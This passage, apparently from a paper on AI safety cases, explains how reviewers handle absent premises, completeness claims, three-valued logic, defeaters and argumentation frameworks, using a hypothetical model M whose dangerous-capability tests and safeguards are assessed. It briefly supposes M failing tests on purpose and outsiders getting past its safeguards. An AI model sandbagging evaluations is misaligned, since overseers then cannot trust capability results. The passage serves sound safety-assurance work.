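3. Find the weakest statement that rules the counterexample out. "The testers used every known method" is a strong claim, and might still not be enough. "If M could do the task, it would have succeeded in these tests" is enough, and commits the developer to nothing about other tasks. This is P2.

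The third step needs some judgement because the weakest statement of all is the side-claim that just restates the inference. A reviewer should look for the weakest statement that someone could investigate without already knowing whether the conclusion is true.

Rushby argues that any reasonable inductive step must be close to a deductive one, so there must be some missing statement that would complete it. If nobody can imagine one, the step is a fallacy. If the writer knows anything about the missing statement, it would be irresponsible to leave it out. Another repair he mentions is to keep the premises and weaken the conclusion. The developer would then say that either M cannot do the task or the tests did not draw out its full ability. P1 and P3 establish only this, which is much less than the developer's original sentence suggested.

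Supplying a premise on someone else's behalf is risky because different premises can fill the same gap. Suppose the developer states P1, P3 and P5 and concludes C, and adding either P2 or P4 would complete the argument. Software that searches for missing hypotheses has the same problem. In an example from Reiter and de Kleer, the search finds two simplest hypotheses that would explain an observation, besides the trivial one of assuming the observation itself. Logic can be used to list the possible premises, but not to tell which one the developer had in mind. A reviewer who supplies P2 and refutes it may be attacking an argument that nobody made, and one who supplies P4 may credit the developer with safeguards it never tested. It is safer to mark the premise as the reviewer's suggestion and ask the developer to accept it or offer another.

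In the RobotCorp case, the decision-maker is deciding whether to pay for more work on the project. The case is therefore only an argument that a safety case could be made once the company has put certain controls in place and gathered the evidence. A hurried reader could easily supply the premise "the controls are in place", which would turn it into an argument that the agent is safe to deploy now. The paper explicitly says the case is not that argument.

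### Why a necessary premise cannot be averaged away

Suppose a committee scores M's five premises out of 100, gives them equal weight, and approves any case that averages at least 75. P1 to P4 score 100. P5 scores 0 because the red team has found a second route to severe harm. The average is 80, so the committee approves the case even though C does not follow from the other four premises.

The average can also mislead in the other direction. If the developer has excellent evidence for P4 and P5 but has not tested M at all, the case scores 40 and fails, although P4 and P5 are enough to derive C. If P4 scores 0 instead, the average is 80 again, but this time C follows through the tests. The committee therefore cannot tell from an average of 80 whether the argument is sound.

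Averaging makes more sense when items can substitute for each other. Rushby observes that when several items of evidence support one claim, each adds some weight, whereas the subclaims in a reasoning step are normally all needed. A strong red-team report might therefore make up for patchy usage logs as evidence for P4, but no amount of evidence for P4 can compensate for losing P5.

He also shows a subtler way to make the same mistake. The detailed requirements for a piece of software should include everything the system's requirements call for and nothing else. In one flawed argument, he keeps the first half of this condition as a premise but replaces the second half with a statement about accurate algorithms. The second half moves to a list of items that merely increase confidence. The argument is no longer persuasive, and he says no addition to that list can repair it.

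Published methods for scoring safety arguments have had trouble with necessary premises. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of these methods for NASA. One calculates a weighted average throughout. Another includes an example in which confidence that a computation is correct is the weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof, so a flawless proof could partly compensate for a wrong specification. Graydon and Holloway looked for inputs that would give implausible results, usually by modifying the proposers' own examples, and found them for nine of the twelve methods. These counterexamples don't show how often the methods go wrong in ordinary use, but the proposers had mostly offered a single worked example as evidence of reliability. Graydon and Holloway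 concluded that the methods needed more validation before being used to help decide whether to field a critical system.

Multiplying avoids the problem with P5, since anything times zero is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a product rule of this kind. Under this rule, confidence shrinks as arguments grow. Five independent premises that are each 95% likely give a product of about 77%, and twenty give about 36%. They used to recommend the rule but no longer do so for general use, partly because the result hardly depends on the shape of the argument. They now check first that the argument is logically sound, which requires every subclaim to be true, then look for objections, and only then estimate probabilities. For systems that pose less risk, they would lower the thresholds for evidence but still require logical soundness.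 M's case would fail the first check, so they would not estimate a probability for it.

Reviewers will rarely be certain that a premise is false. If they think P5 is 60% likely to be true, the probability that all the premises on either route are true is at most 60%, however likely the other premises are.

### The premise that nothing has been left out

P5 is a completeness premise, a statement that a list leaves nothing out. Here the list has one item, the dangerous task. Most safety arguments need such a premise because they go through a list of hazards or components and conclude that the whole system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence in such a step that the list is complete and that what holds for each item holds for all of them together.

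Rushby discusses an example that fails the second requirement. An imaginary control system has three hazards. Its engineers have eliminated the first, reduced the second to less than one occurrence in a million years, and reduced the third to less than one in a thousand years. The argument assumes that these are the only hazards. Rushby labels it deductive but points out that it overlooks combinations of hazards. Similarly, M might give modest help with two tasks, neither of which could lead to severe harm alone.

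A developer cannot easily avoid the completeness premise by choosing another argument. Comparing M with an older model can support C without P5, but that argument depends on P6, the premise that M is no riskier than the older model. Supporting P6 requires showing that the comparison covered every respect that matters. The developer could drop the completeness premise by claiming only that M cannot do three named tasks. That claim may be true and well supported, but it doesn't establish whether M is safe enough to release.

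Evidence for completeness mostly concerns the search for other routes to severe harm. The developer can describe how the red team searched and report that it found none. How much this supports P5 depends on how likely the team was to find a route if there was one. Suppose the chance was 70%. The report of no further routes would then have a probability of 1 if P5 is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the measure of evidential weight that Bloomfield and Rushby favour would be 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. If the chance was only 10%, the measure would be about 0.05. These figures are invented, and in practice nobody knows the true ones. A developer could check how often the team finds routes the developer already knows about, but a team that is good at finding familiar routes may still miss an unfamiliar one.

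Even a mathematical proof of safety depends on further premises. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) considers proofs that a mathematical model of a system is safe. Such a proof covers the deployed system only if that system can do nothing that the model cannot, which is a claim about the world that no proof in arithmetic establishes. The proof-checking software can also be faulty. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed several flaws that AI systems had helped to find, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to derive a contradiction.

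Rushby considers the argument, associated with the philosopher Carl Hempel, that unknown exceptions rule out deductive steps altogether. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. On this view, if nobody can list all the exceptions to a law of physics, nobody can do so for a safety argument either, so every step in a safety argument is inductive.

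Rushby admits that presenting such a step as deductive is, philosophically, hubris. He defends it, as he defends deductive steps in general, on the grounds that it helps reviewers. It helps if they treat P5 as a challenge and look for other routes. But if they take "deductive" to mean that someone has already looked, they may search less hard than they would if the developer had acknowledged gaps in the argument.

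## The different ways a premise can be absent

Suppose a reviewer finds no evidence for P2, the statement that the tests drew out M's full ability. The developer may never have thought of P2. It may have scheduled a better test for next week, run one and got a muddled result, or have a good report that it won't show to outsiders. In each case P2 is an absent premise, one that the chain needs and the reviewer cannot rely on. But each case requires the developer to do something different, and a reviewer who writes only "P2: not established" doesn't tell the developer what to do.

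### Seven kinds of absence

| Kind of absence | Example from M's case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never stated | The developer argues from P1 and P3 to I and does not mention P2 | Write the premise down and ask the developer to accept or replace it |
| Stated without evidence | The developer says that safeguards block the task and cites nothing | Find evidence, or weaken the claim |
| Evidence planned | The developer will fine-tune M on the task next week | Run the test, after fixing what result would count |
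| Unclear result | The fine-tuned M finishes half of the task | Run a test that separates the possibilities |
| Refuted | An outsider gets past the safeguards | Fix the safeguards, or drop P4 and use another route to C |
| Out of date | The red team attacked a filter that the developer has since replaced | Test the new filter, or bring back the old one |
| Withheld | The red-team report describes working attacks, so the developer keeps it secret | Let a reviewer read it in confidence |

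The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) describes a common problem in which a writer breaks a claim down, reaches the bottom, and finds that the evidence is missing or covers only part of what the claim says. If no more evidence can be found, the writer has to work out what the existing evidence does support, reword the lowest claim to match, and check every claim above it. For example, M's developer may find that the safeguards stopped nine out of ten attacks. P4 then becomes "safeguards block most attempts", G no longer follows from it, and the developer must either do without the safeguards route or make a weaker claim than C.

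An unclear result and a refutation both weaken the developer's case, but they score differently on the measure that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. If M finishes half of the task after fine-tuning, and this result had a probability of 0.4 whether or not P2 is true, the measure is 0 and the reviewer has learned nothing about P2. If M finishes the whole task, the result might have a probability of 0.75 if P2 is false but only 0.05 if P2 is true, since the fine-tuning would have had to teach M something new. The measure is then (0.05 − 0.75) / (0.05 + 0.75) = −0.875, which is strong evidence against P2. Repeating an uninformative test won't help the reviewer, and after evidence this strong, further testing is unlikely to restore support for P2.

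Change over time can make a premise unknown or false, depending on its wording. When the developer replaces the filter, P4 becomes unknown, because the new filter may work just as well. When the developer updates M, P3 becomes false, because it is the claim that the tested and deployed versions are the same. The old test log is still accurate about the old version. For such evidence, the GSN standard recommends being honest about its limits and restricting the claim accordingly.

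A withheld premise may have excellent support, in which case the developer can derive C even though the reader cannot, and neither has made a mistake. If an independent expert reads the secret report and vouches for it, the reader can use P4 again, but only by accepting the new premise that the expert is competent and saw everything that mattered.

### Closed-world and open-world rules

When a premise is absent, the reviewer has to give it some value. Under a closed-world rule, a statement counts as false if it can't be derived from the record, while under an open-world rule it stays unknown until the record proves or disproves it.

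The closed-world rule treats any fact missing from a record as false. People use it when they read a train timetable and conclude that no train runs at three in the morning because none is listed. This works because the railway lists all its trains. *A Knowledge Engineering Primer* (2023) gives an example with a less complete record, a table that lists gluten as an allergen in wheat flour and sausages, and soya as an allergen in dark soy sauce. A program that follows the closed-world rule concludes that soy sauce, cream and peanuts contain no gluten. Nobody entered that fact for any of them, and many soy sauces are brewed with wheat. A program that follows the open-world rule would call peanuts gluten-free only if someone had explicitly recorded it.

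*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tests whether language models can apply the open-world and closed-world rules when told which one is in force. It gives a model the same facts and inference rule three times, changing only the instructions about statements the model can neither find nor derive. In one item about a cloud deployment, a condition of the inference rule is missing, and the right answer under the open-world instructions is "unknown". The third version of the instructions uses a local closed-world rule, which treats only certain listed categories of information as complete.

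M's developer could go wrong by mixing the two rules. The test log contains no case of M doing the dangerous task. Under the open-world rule, "M can do the task" is unknown, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Under the closed-world rule, it is false, so I, "M cannot do the task", is true. The developer would then be treating a lack of evidence that M can do the task as evidence that it can't, without using P2. An untested model would pass in the same way, since its log would contain no successes either.

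The closed-world rule also gives the opposite answer from the same evidence if the developer writes an entry for I instead of one for "M can do the task". Nobody can derive I without P2, so the rule counts I as false, which means that M can do the task.

The argument also needs a reason to think that this part of the record is complete. P2 provides that reason, because it means that if M could do the task, the log would show a success. P5 provides the corresponding reason for the list of routes to severe harm. A developer can therefore use a local closed-world rule if the developer states which records are complete and justifies each claim. A log that the test software fills in automatically probably contains every run, but a list of ways to misuse M is almost certainly incomplete.

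The closed-world rule can produce contradictions. Suppose a reviewer has established that either M cannot do the task or the tests missed an ability, but cannot show which. Neither half follows from the record alone, so the rule makes both false, which contradicts what the reviewer established. According to *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024), the original paper on the two assumptions showed that this cannot happen in a Horn database. M's rules qualify because each has a single conclusion and no negated conditions, but adding an "either/or" finding like the reviewer's can introduce a contradiction.

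The closed-world rule is still appropriate for some purposes. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) uses it to check that a dataset contains all the information that later software will need. A safety reviewer can check the developer's file in the same way. The answer to "Does the file establish C?" is no until the developer has supplied every premise on at least one route, which is how the burden of proof in a safety case works. But "Can M cause severe harm?" is a question about the world, and a gap in the file leaves its answer unknown. A reviewer limited to two verdicts will find it hard to keep these questions separate. In *When Verification Fails* (2026), models judge claims against clinical trials, tables and charts as "feasible" or "infeasible". Under one set of instructions, the model must not reject a claim merely because evidence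 is missing, while under another it must reject a claim if any part lacks explicit support. In both cases, a claim with no evidence for or against it has to go into one of the two categories.

Logic programmers call the closed-world step "negation as failure". *Graph-based Interpretation of Normal Logic Programs* (Li, Salazar and Gupta, 2021) explains that a program may conclude "not *s*" when it tries to prove *s* and fails. A policy of releasing M unless someone has shown that it is dangerous works the same way, so it would release an untested model, whereas a policy of releasing M only once the developer has derived C would not.

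### Three values instead of two

A reviewer needs three values (true, false and unknown) to distinguish a refuted premise from one that is not settled. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene published tables for combining these values. If we rank them from lowest to highest as false, unknown and true, joint support takes the lowest value among its premises and alternative support takes the highest value among its routes.

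| A | B | A and B (joint) | A or B (alternative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | unknown | unknown | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| unknown | false | false | unknown |
| false | false | false | false |

For P1 to P5, "true" means that the reviewer accepts the premise and "false" means that evidence has refuted it. For I, G and C, the values describe the developer's case. "True" means that the case goes through, and "false" means that it cannot go through by any route the developer has written down. Here are some possible states of M's case, all with P1 true:

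| P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | C through tests | C through safeguards | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | unknown | unknown | true | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| false | true | unknown | true | false | unknown | unknown |
| false | true | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | true | false | true | false | false | false |
| true | true | true | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
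| true | true | true | false | false | false | false |

In the second row, the developer can no longer use the tests to support C but may still be able to use the safeguards, which may hold. A closed-world reviewer would put "false" in both the second and fourth rows, although the developer has a useful next step in the second and needs a new argument in the fourth. In the fifth row, everything except P5 is in order, but C is still unknown because both routes use P5.

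Kleene's tables sometimes mark a conclusion as unknown when it is justified. Suppose the developer does not know whether customers will connect M to a web browser, but has one good argument for C if they do and another if they don't. C follows either way, but each argument has an unknown premise, so the table for alternatives marks C as unknown. A reviewer can catch this by setting the doubtful premise to true, then to false, and checking whether C comes out true both times.

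### Reasons for "false" and "unknown"

A reviewer who marks C as false or unknown should be able to explain why, just as one who marks it true should. Justification theory provides a way to do this. Marc Denecker began it in his 1993 doctoral thesis to define what logic programs mean, and it is separate from Artemov's justification logic, despite the similar name. A logic program is a list of rules much like M's, each with a conclusion and some conditions. Programmers write rules only for how a statement becomes true, so the reasons for its being false have to come from somewhere else.

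Marynissen, Bogaerts and Denecker (2020), in *Exploiting Game Theory for Analysing Justifications*, describe the method, which they call complementation. Take every rule that leads to a statement and pick one condition from each. If all the conditions picked are false, every rule fails, and so does the statement. Two rules lead to C, one from I and P5 and the other from G and P5. There are four ways to pick:

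- I from one rule and G from the other, so C fails if I and G both fail.
- I and P5, so C fails if both fail.
- P5 and G, so C fails if both fail.
- P5 from both rules, so C fails if P5 fails.

The second and third add nothing, because the falsity of P5 is enough by itself. The reviewer then does the same for I, which fails if any one of P1, P2 and P3 fails, and for G, which fails if P4 does. This gives a complete list of the ways the developer's case can fail: P5 is false, or P4 is false together with at least one of P1, P2 and P3.

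A justification, in this theory, is a graph that starts at a statement and links each statement to all the conditions of one of its rules, until it reaches premises that have no rules of their own. Jansen, Devriendt and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing a Relevance Tracker Module*, give each such graph a value. Leaving loops aside, the value is false if any end point is false, true if all are true, and unknown otherwise. A statement is true if some justification for it has the value true, false if some justification for its negation has the value true, and unknown otherwise.

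An "unknown" therefore comes with two explanations, one for why the conclusion is not true and one for why it is not false. Suppose only P1 and P5 are true and nobody has settled P2, P3 or P4. C is not true because every justification for it ends in unknown premises, either P4 or both P2 and P3. C is not false because that would require refuting P4 and at least one of P2 and P3. The reviewer can give the developer both explanations in two sentences.

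The theory also covers loops, in which a justification never reaches an end point. If the developer supports P2 with I and I with P2, and has nothing else for either, the loop has the value false. However, a loop of failures is acceptable as an explanation, such as when P2 has no support because I has none, and I has none because P2 has none. Loops that mix support with failure have the value unknown. For example, if the testing team will fine-tune M unless the red team does, and the red team will do it unless the testing team does, these two rules don't determine whether either team will run the test. Li and colleagues describe the same outcome in the well-founded semantics, a standard three-valued reading of logic programs.

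A reason for "not C" explains why C is false only if "not C" is always true exactly when C is false. Marynissen and colleagues construct a way of valuing loops under which this equivalence fails. They also prove that it holds in finite systems whenever the valuation meets two technical conditions, and that all the usual semantics for logic programs meet them. M's chain is finite and has no loops, so its reviewer need not worry about this.

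A more serious problem for a safety reviewer is the meaning of "false". As *An Infinitary and a Cyclic Sequent Calculus for Non-Monotone Inductive Definitions* (2026) explains, Denecker interprets a logic program as a set of definitions. A definition covers every way for a statement to be true, so the statement is false if they all fail. The four rules for M list all the developer's arguments but do not define safety, so if they all fail, M may still be safe for a reason that nobody has written down. Complementation brings back the closed-world rule, applied to rules instead of facts. This is harmless as long as the reviewer takes "C is false" to mean that this case for C has failed.

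### Finding what would complete the chain

The developer mainly wants to know what to do next. It can treat the question "why can C not be derived?" as a request for the smallest sets of premises that would complete the chain. Starting from the minimal support sets, {P1, P2, P3, P5} and {P4, P5}, the reviewer can find them in four steps:

1. Discard any set that contains a refuted premise.
2. From each remaining set, remove the premises that are already true.
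3. Discard any result that contains another result.
4. Report what is left.

If P1 and P5 hold and the other premises are unknown, the first step removes nothing. Removing P1 and P5 then leaves {P2, P3} and {P4}. Neither contains the other, so both are answers. The developer can complete the chain by establishing both P2 and P3, or by establishing P4.

| State of the case | Smallest completing sets |
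|---|---|
| P1 and P5 true, the rest unknown | {P2, P3} or {P4} |
| P1 and P5 true, P4 refuted, the rest unknown | {P2, P3} |
| P1 and P5 true, P2 refuted, the rest unknown | {P4} |
| P1 true, the rest unknown | {P2, P3, P5} or {P4, P5} |
| P4 and P5 true | The empty set: nothing is missing |
| P5 refuted | None: no set would complete the chain |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, especially if software prints a blank for both. The developer has finished in one case but needs a new argument in the other. For example, if the red team has found a second route to severe harm, the developer might write a new premise about that route and new rules that use it.

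"Smallest" here means minimal, as it does for support sets. {P4} has fewer premises than {P2, P3}, but P3 may take an afternoon with two file records, while P4 may need a month of attacks by an outside team. The developer has to add information about time and effort itself. It might also prefer to complete both routes, so that C would still be supported if either one were lost.

Like the support sets, the answers are only as good as the list of premises. If the developer left out P2, the calculation would give {P3} or {P4}, and the developer would think it only needed to compare two files.

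Jansen and colleagues describe a quicker, rougher test, which they use to stop a logic solver from wasting effort. The conclusion is relevant until it is justified, and any other statement is relevant if it is not yet justified and something relevant depends on it. Once P4 and P5 are true, C is justified, so P2 and P3 stop being relevant. The test keeps every premise that could help, but it may also keep some that can't. If P2 is false, for example, establishing P3 would achieve nothing, so the completing sets leave it out, but the test still counts P3 as relevant because I is not justified.

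Other researchers have worked on the same question for logic programs. *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming* (2018), a survey of explanation methods, covers why-not provenance, which explains why a single statement is or is not among a program's conclusions. The survey classes the formal theory of justifications as explaining a whole set of conclusions at once. A reviewer of M who cares only about C would probably find an explanation of a single statement easier to use.

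### Marks for absent premises

GSN has two main ways to show that a claim lacks support. A diamond under a goal marks the goal as undeveloped, and an oval with the letter A marks an assumption, which the standard calls "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The two have very different effects on the conclusion.

When only P1 and P5 are true and the developer draws P4 with a diamond, a reviewer will give P4 the value unknown, and C is unknown. If the developer instead draws P4 as an assumption, then under the standard the claims above it are asserted in a context where it is true. C then comes out true, although nobody has done any more testing. The developer has shown only that C is true if P4 is true. Reviewers should write the assumptions next to the conclusion whenever its value depends on them.

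Assumptions also have more than one use. Adelard's guidance for its safety-case software says that they can indicate uncertainty or show that another party is dealing with the matter. If P4 is in an oval, a reader cannot tell whether the developer is unsure about the safeguards or has left them to the company that runs the servers. GSN has a more specific mark, "to be supported by contract", which means that an argument in another module of the case will support the claim, under an agreement that the writer has not yet specified. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable version of GSN, treats this mark and the diamond as properties of a goal, so a program can list every goal that has either.

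M's two routes are also hard to represent in GSN. Under the standard, when two strategies support one goal, both are required. GSN has a symbol for a choice among alternatives, but only for use in patterns, which are templates that a writer fills in to produce the finished argument. If the developer draws the tests and the safeguards under C and leaves P4 undeveloped, a reader who follows the standard will conclude that C is incomplete, even though under M's rules C is true if P1, P2, P3 and P5 are.

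In *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026), independent researcher Raunak Jain addresses AI assistants that agree too readily with the experts they advise. Jain proposes that every premise behind a decision should carry one of four statuses: draft, contested, committed or rejected. In the paper's worked example, a pupil scores 85% on physics drills, and his teacher is about to move him on, relying on the premise that a high drill score means he can apply the idea elsewhere. That premise starts as a draft. It becomes contested when the pupil cannot explain the idea in his own words, and it could become committed only after a test that checks for understanding. In general, a premise becomes committed only if its evidence meets a threshold set by the expert and it does not violate constraints already committed to.

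The two systems cover the seven kinds of absence as follows:

| Kind of absence | GSN | Jain's statuses |
|---|---|---|
| Never stated | No mark | No status |
| Stated without evidence | Diamond or assumption | Draft |
| Evidence planned | Diamond | Draft |
| Unclear result | No mark of its own | Draft or contested |
| Refuted | A cross over the element | Rejected |
| Out of date | No mark of its own | Committed, until someone notices a conflict |
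| Withheld | No mark of its own | No status |

Neither system can mark a premise that nobody has written down. The closest thing is the dummy side-claim, "something missing here", that Bloomfield and Rushby suggest for an incomplete step. Both systems also treat a claim whose test is due tomorrow like one nobody has looked into. The cross belongs to an extension of GSN for recording objections, so a writer who uses only the diamond and the assumption cannot show a refutation.

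Out-of-date premises are the most worrying gap because the other kinds look incomplete. In GSN, a red-team report on last month's filter is drawn in the same kind of circle as a current one. In Jain's scheme, the premise that the report supports keeps the status "committed" until a new observation conflicts with it. He does require a log of evidence and revisions, which would let a careful reader discover the problem. A recheck date for each piece of evidence would be a simple addition to either system.

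Jain also gives a rule for acting on the statuses. A decision can go ahead only if every load-bearing premise it depends on is committed, or if the expert overrides the rule and the system logs the risk. Jain explains "load-bearing" in two ways, which can give different results for M's chain. In one place it means a premise whose truth determines the action, and in another it means a premise on the path from the pending action to anything uncommitted. Suppose P1, P2, P3 and P5 are committed and P4 is a draft. The first meaning lets M go ahead because P4 does not determine whether C holds, but the second blocks M because P4 is on a path to C. Minimal support sets would settle the question, because the developer needs to commit only the premises in one of them. Jain's paper makes testable predictions but reports no trial of the scheme.

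*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing computer failures that makes finer distinctions among things not yet known. AI agents break each possible cause of a failure into claims and judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. The system also records which evidence is missing and which checks to run next. An investigation without a clear answer can end as "need more evidence", if useful checks remain, or "stalled", if they have mostly run out. For M, these two outcomes would distinguish a developer with a test still to run from one whose tests all came back unclear.

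Bi and colleagues compared their system with a version that lacked these records on 66 real incidents. With the records, the average score for the final diagnosis was 57.7 rather than 51.0, and the score for the quality of the investigation was 50.5 rather than 44.0. The system reached a conclusion in 62 of the 66 cases, compared with 65 without the records. Bi and colleagues regard some of that difference as a benefit, because the evidence did not always justify a conclusion. The scores came from automated comparison with reference accounts that were not fully verified, and finding the cause of an outage is a different task from judging whether a model is safe. However, the experiment is some evidence that recording why a question is still open can improve the answers as well as the documentation.

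## Objections to a premise or a step, and the doubt they leave

Even when M's developer has current evidence for every premise and shows all of it to reviewers, a reviewer may have a specific reason to doubt a premise or a step. Such a reason is called a defeater. For example, "The testers never let M run its own code" is a defeater because the developer can find out whether it is true and whether M does better when it can run code. "Tests can always miss something" is too vague to count, since the developer cannot do anything about it.

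### What a defeater can challenge

Safety engineers sort defeaters by the part of the argument they challenge:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a conclusion is false. An outside researcher posts a recording of M completing the dangerous task, which contradicts I.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to think that a premise is false or its evidence unreliable. An engineer finds that the test software deleted the records of two successful runs, so P1 is false.
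- An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that a conclusion does not follow even if the premises are true. A reviewer notices that "the task" means a laboratory exercise in I and a real attack in P5. Both statements could then be true without C following from them.

The kind of defeater depends partly on how the developer wrote the argument. The objection that the testers used poor prompts undermines P2 if the developer stated it, but undercuts the step from P1 to I if the developer left P2 out. An objection to a written statement seems easier to answer.

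People use these names inconsistently. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) and Barrett and colleagues use the same three kinds as the list above. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has only rebutting and undercutting defeaters, and Bloomfield and Rushby count weak evidence as undercutting. Computer scientists who study argumentation may use "undercut" for an attack on a premise, as Jureta, Siena and colleagues do in *Theory of Regulatory Compliance for Requirements Engineering* (2018). A reviewer can avoid the confusion by naming the statement or rule that an objection challenges.

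Barrett and colleagues describe how Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and testing safety cases, handles a defeater. The challenged claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until someone settles the defeater. If the defeater turns out to be right, the challenged claim becomes false when the defeater was its exact opposite, and otherwise stays unsupported. These rules suit an argument that needs all of its claims, but in M's chain, a defeater against P2 would still leave the safeguards route to C open.

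### Assurance 2.0's demand

Bloomfield and Rushby take their standard for a finished case from the theory of knowledge. The case must be indefeasible, which means that its writers have dealt with every objection they found and that "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". This is a weaker demand than certainty, because the writers may leave a doubt in place if they have examined it and consciously accepted it. The case fails the standard if they ignore a doubt they know about, or if there may be doubts they don't know about.

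To meet the standard, a safety case has to document a systematic search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this record to the log in which engineers list a system's hazards and what they did about each. They want the search partly to counter confirmation bias, because the people who write a safety case are trying to support the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the team first look for defeaters itself, perhaps with help from a language model, then ask colleagues who did not work on the case, and then ask outsiders. They compare the result to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are biased in opposite directions. The comparison is imperfect, since the developer of an AI system usually controls most of the evidence.

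Bloomfield and Rushby say that a defeater must itself be defeated, either by analysis showing that it was mistaken or by a change to the system or its case. Suppose a reviewer says that the testers never let M run its own code. The developer might find a log showing that they did. If they did not, the developer can repeat the tests and let M run its code. If M fails again, the objection no longer matters, but if M succeeds, P1 is false and the developer has to rely on the safeguards.

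Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which testers use to judge whether an outcome is correct. Engineers support the claim that the oracle is sound by reporting that it worked on the previous version of the system. A critic asks whether the requirements have changed since then, and the engineers say they have changed slightly. The old results would be the same whether or not the oracle can judge the new requirements, so they score zero on the measure of evidential weight described earlier. M's developer would face the same objection if its testers had checked their marking scheme only on an older model's answers.

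Requiring that no credible doubt remain raises the same completeness problem as P5. In Bloomfield and Rushby's diagrams, a side-claim has to justify that the listed doubts include all the relevant ones. In one example they are not sure the side-claim is true, so they add an unsupported entry called "other doubts". People can also disagree about which doubts are "credible", and Bloomfield and Rushby would accept a lower bar for setting minor defeaters aside when a system is less critical.

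Another way to look for defeaters is to write a counter-case, a structured argument that the deployment claim is false or unproven. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write it, since that team may see problems the original team missed. A counter-case needs only one strong defeater, just as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer system. A team that works entirely independently may, however, object to an argument that nobody made. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest starting from the original case and treating each of its claims as a possible source of defeaters. For M, the team would begin with "M can do the task", "the tests missed an ability" and "there is another route to severe harm", and try to support each of them.

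### Confidence by elimination

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, based a theory of confidence on this kind of search. In their method, eliminative argumentation, people become more confident in a claim as they list reasons to doubt it and remove them. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, an eliminative argument has five components: claims, evidence, inference rules, defeaters and terminators, which mark where a branch ends. One terminator, "Is OK", applies to an inference rule whose premise and conclusion are logically equivalent, since nothing could undercut it. M's rule P4 → G nearly qualifies, because G does little more than restate P4.

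Goodenough and his colleagues proposed recording progress as a "Baconian probability", written x|y, where y is the number of defeaters and x is the number resolved. Suppose reviewers list four reasons to doubt P2: the testers used poor prompts, did not fine-tune M, did not let it run code, and did not check whether it was failing on purpose. If the developer resolves all but the last, P2 has 3|4. The pair should not be read as a fraction, because a claim with 10|10 has survived more criticism than one with 1|1, although neither has an open objection.

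*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that the theory does not define how much each resolved defeater increases confidence. The count also depends on how people divide up their doubts. If the developer splits the question about prompts into three, one for each language it tested, 3|4 becomes 5|6 with no new evidence. The one open defeater, that M may have failed on purpose, could matter more than all the others.

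Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence or only restore it to what it was before anyone raised the objection. The answer seems to depend on whether the original estimate already allowed for the problem. Suppose a reviewer thinks P2 is 80% likely and attributes half of the remaining doubt to poor prompts. If the developer shows that the prompts were fine, the reviewer's confidence should rise to 80/90, or about 89%. Another reviewer who never considered prompts might start at 90%, fall to 80% on hearing the objection, and return to about 90% on hearing the answer, with no net gain in confidence.

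### Working out which arguments survive

When people answer objections and then object to the answers, it becomes hard to tell which arguments to accept. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a general way to work this out. His framework records only which arguments attack which, not their content. Argument X attacks Y if accepting X is a reason to reject Y.

The labelling procedure has four steps:

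1. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected. An argument with no attackers qualifies immediately.
2. Reject every argument that has at least one accepted attacker.
3. Repeat the first two steps until nothing changes.
4. Mark every remaining argument as undecided.

Here are five arguments about P2:

| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | P2 is true, because the testers tried better prompts and M's score did not improve | None |
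| A2 | The testers never fine-tuned M, so they may have missed an ability | A1 |
| A3 | Another team fine-tuned M, and it failed every run | A2 |
| A4 | M succeeded in the other team's run 40 | A3, A5 |
| A5 | M failed run 40, and the grader misread the output | A4 |

At first the reviewers have only A1 and A2. Nothing attacks A2, so they accept it and reject A1. P2 is now unknown rather than false, because the developer has lost its argument for P2 but nobody has shown that the tests missed an ability.

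Then the developer produces A3. Nothing attacks it, so the reviewers accept it and reject A2. A1's only attacker is now rejected, so they accept A1 again.

Finally, two people disagree about run 40. A4 and A5 attack each other, so the reviewers cannot accept either until they have rejected the other, and both end up undecided, that is, neither accepted nor rejected. A3 has an undecided attacker, so it is undecided too, and the same applies to A2 and then A1. A dispute about one run has removed the support for P2, and the reviewers can see that they should look at the output of run 40 first. Until they do, C is still true if they accept P4 and P5.

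| Arguments so far | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | rejected | accepted | – | – | – |
| A1 to A3 | accepted | rejected | accepted | – | – |
| A1 to A5 | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

Dung also defined sets of arguments that a person could consistently hold together. A set is admissible if no member attacks another and together the members attack every outside attacker. The largest such sets here are {A1, A3, A5} and {A2, A4}, one for each side of the dispute. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of the largest sets and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. A1 is only credulously accepted. The burden of proof is on the developer, so safety reviewers should want sceptical acceptance.

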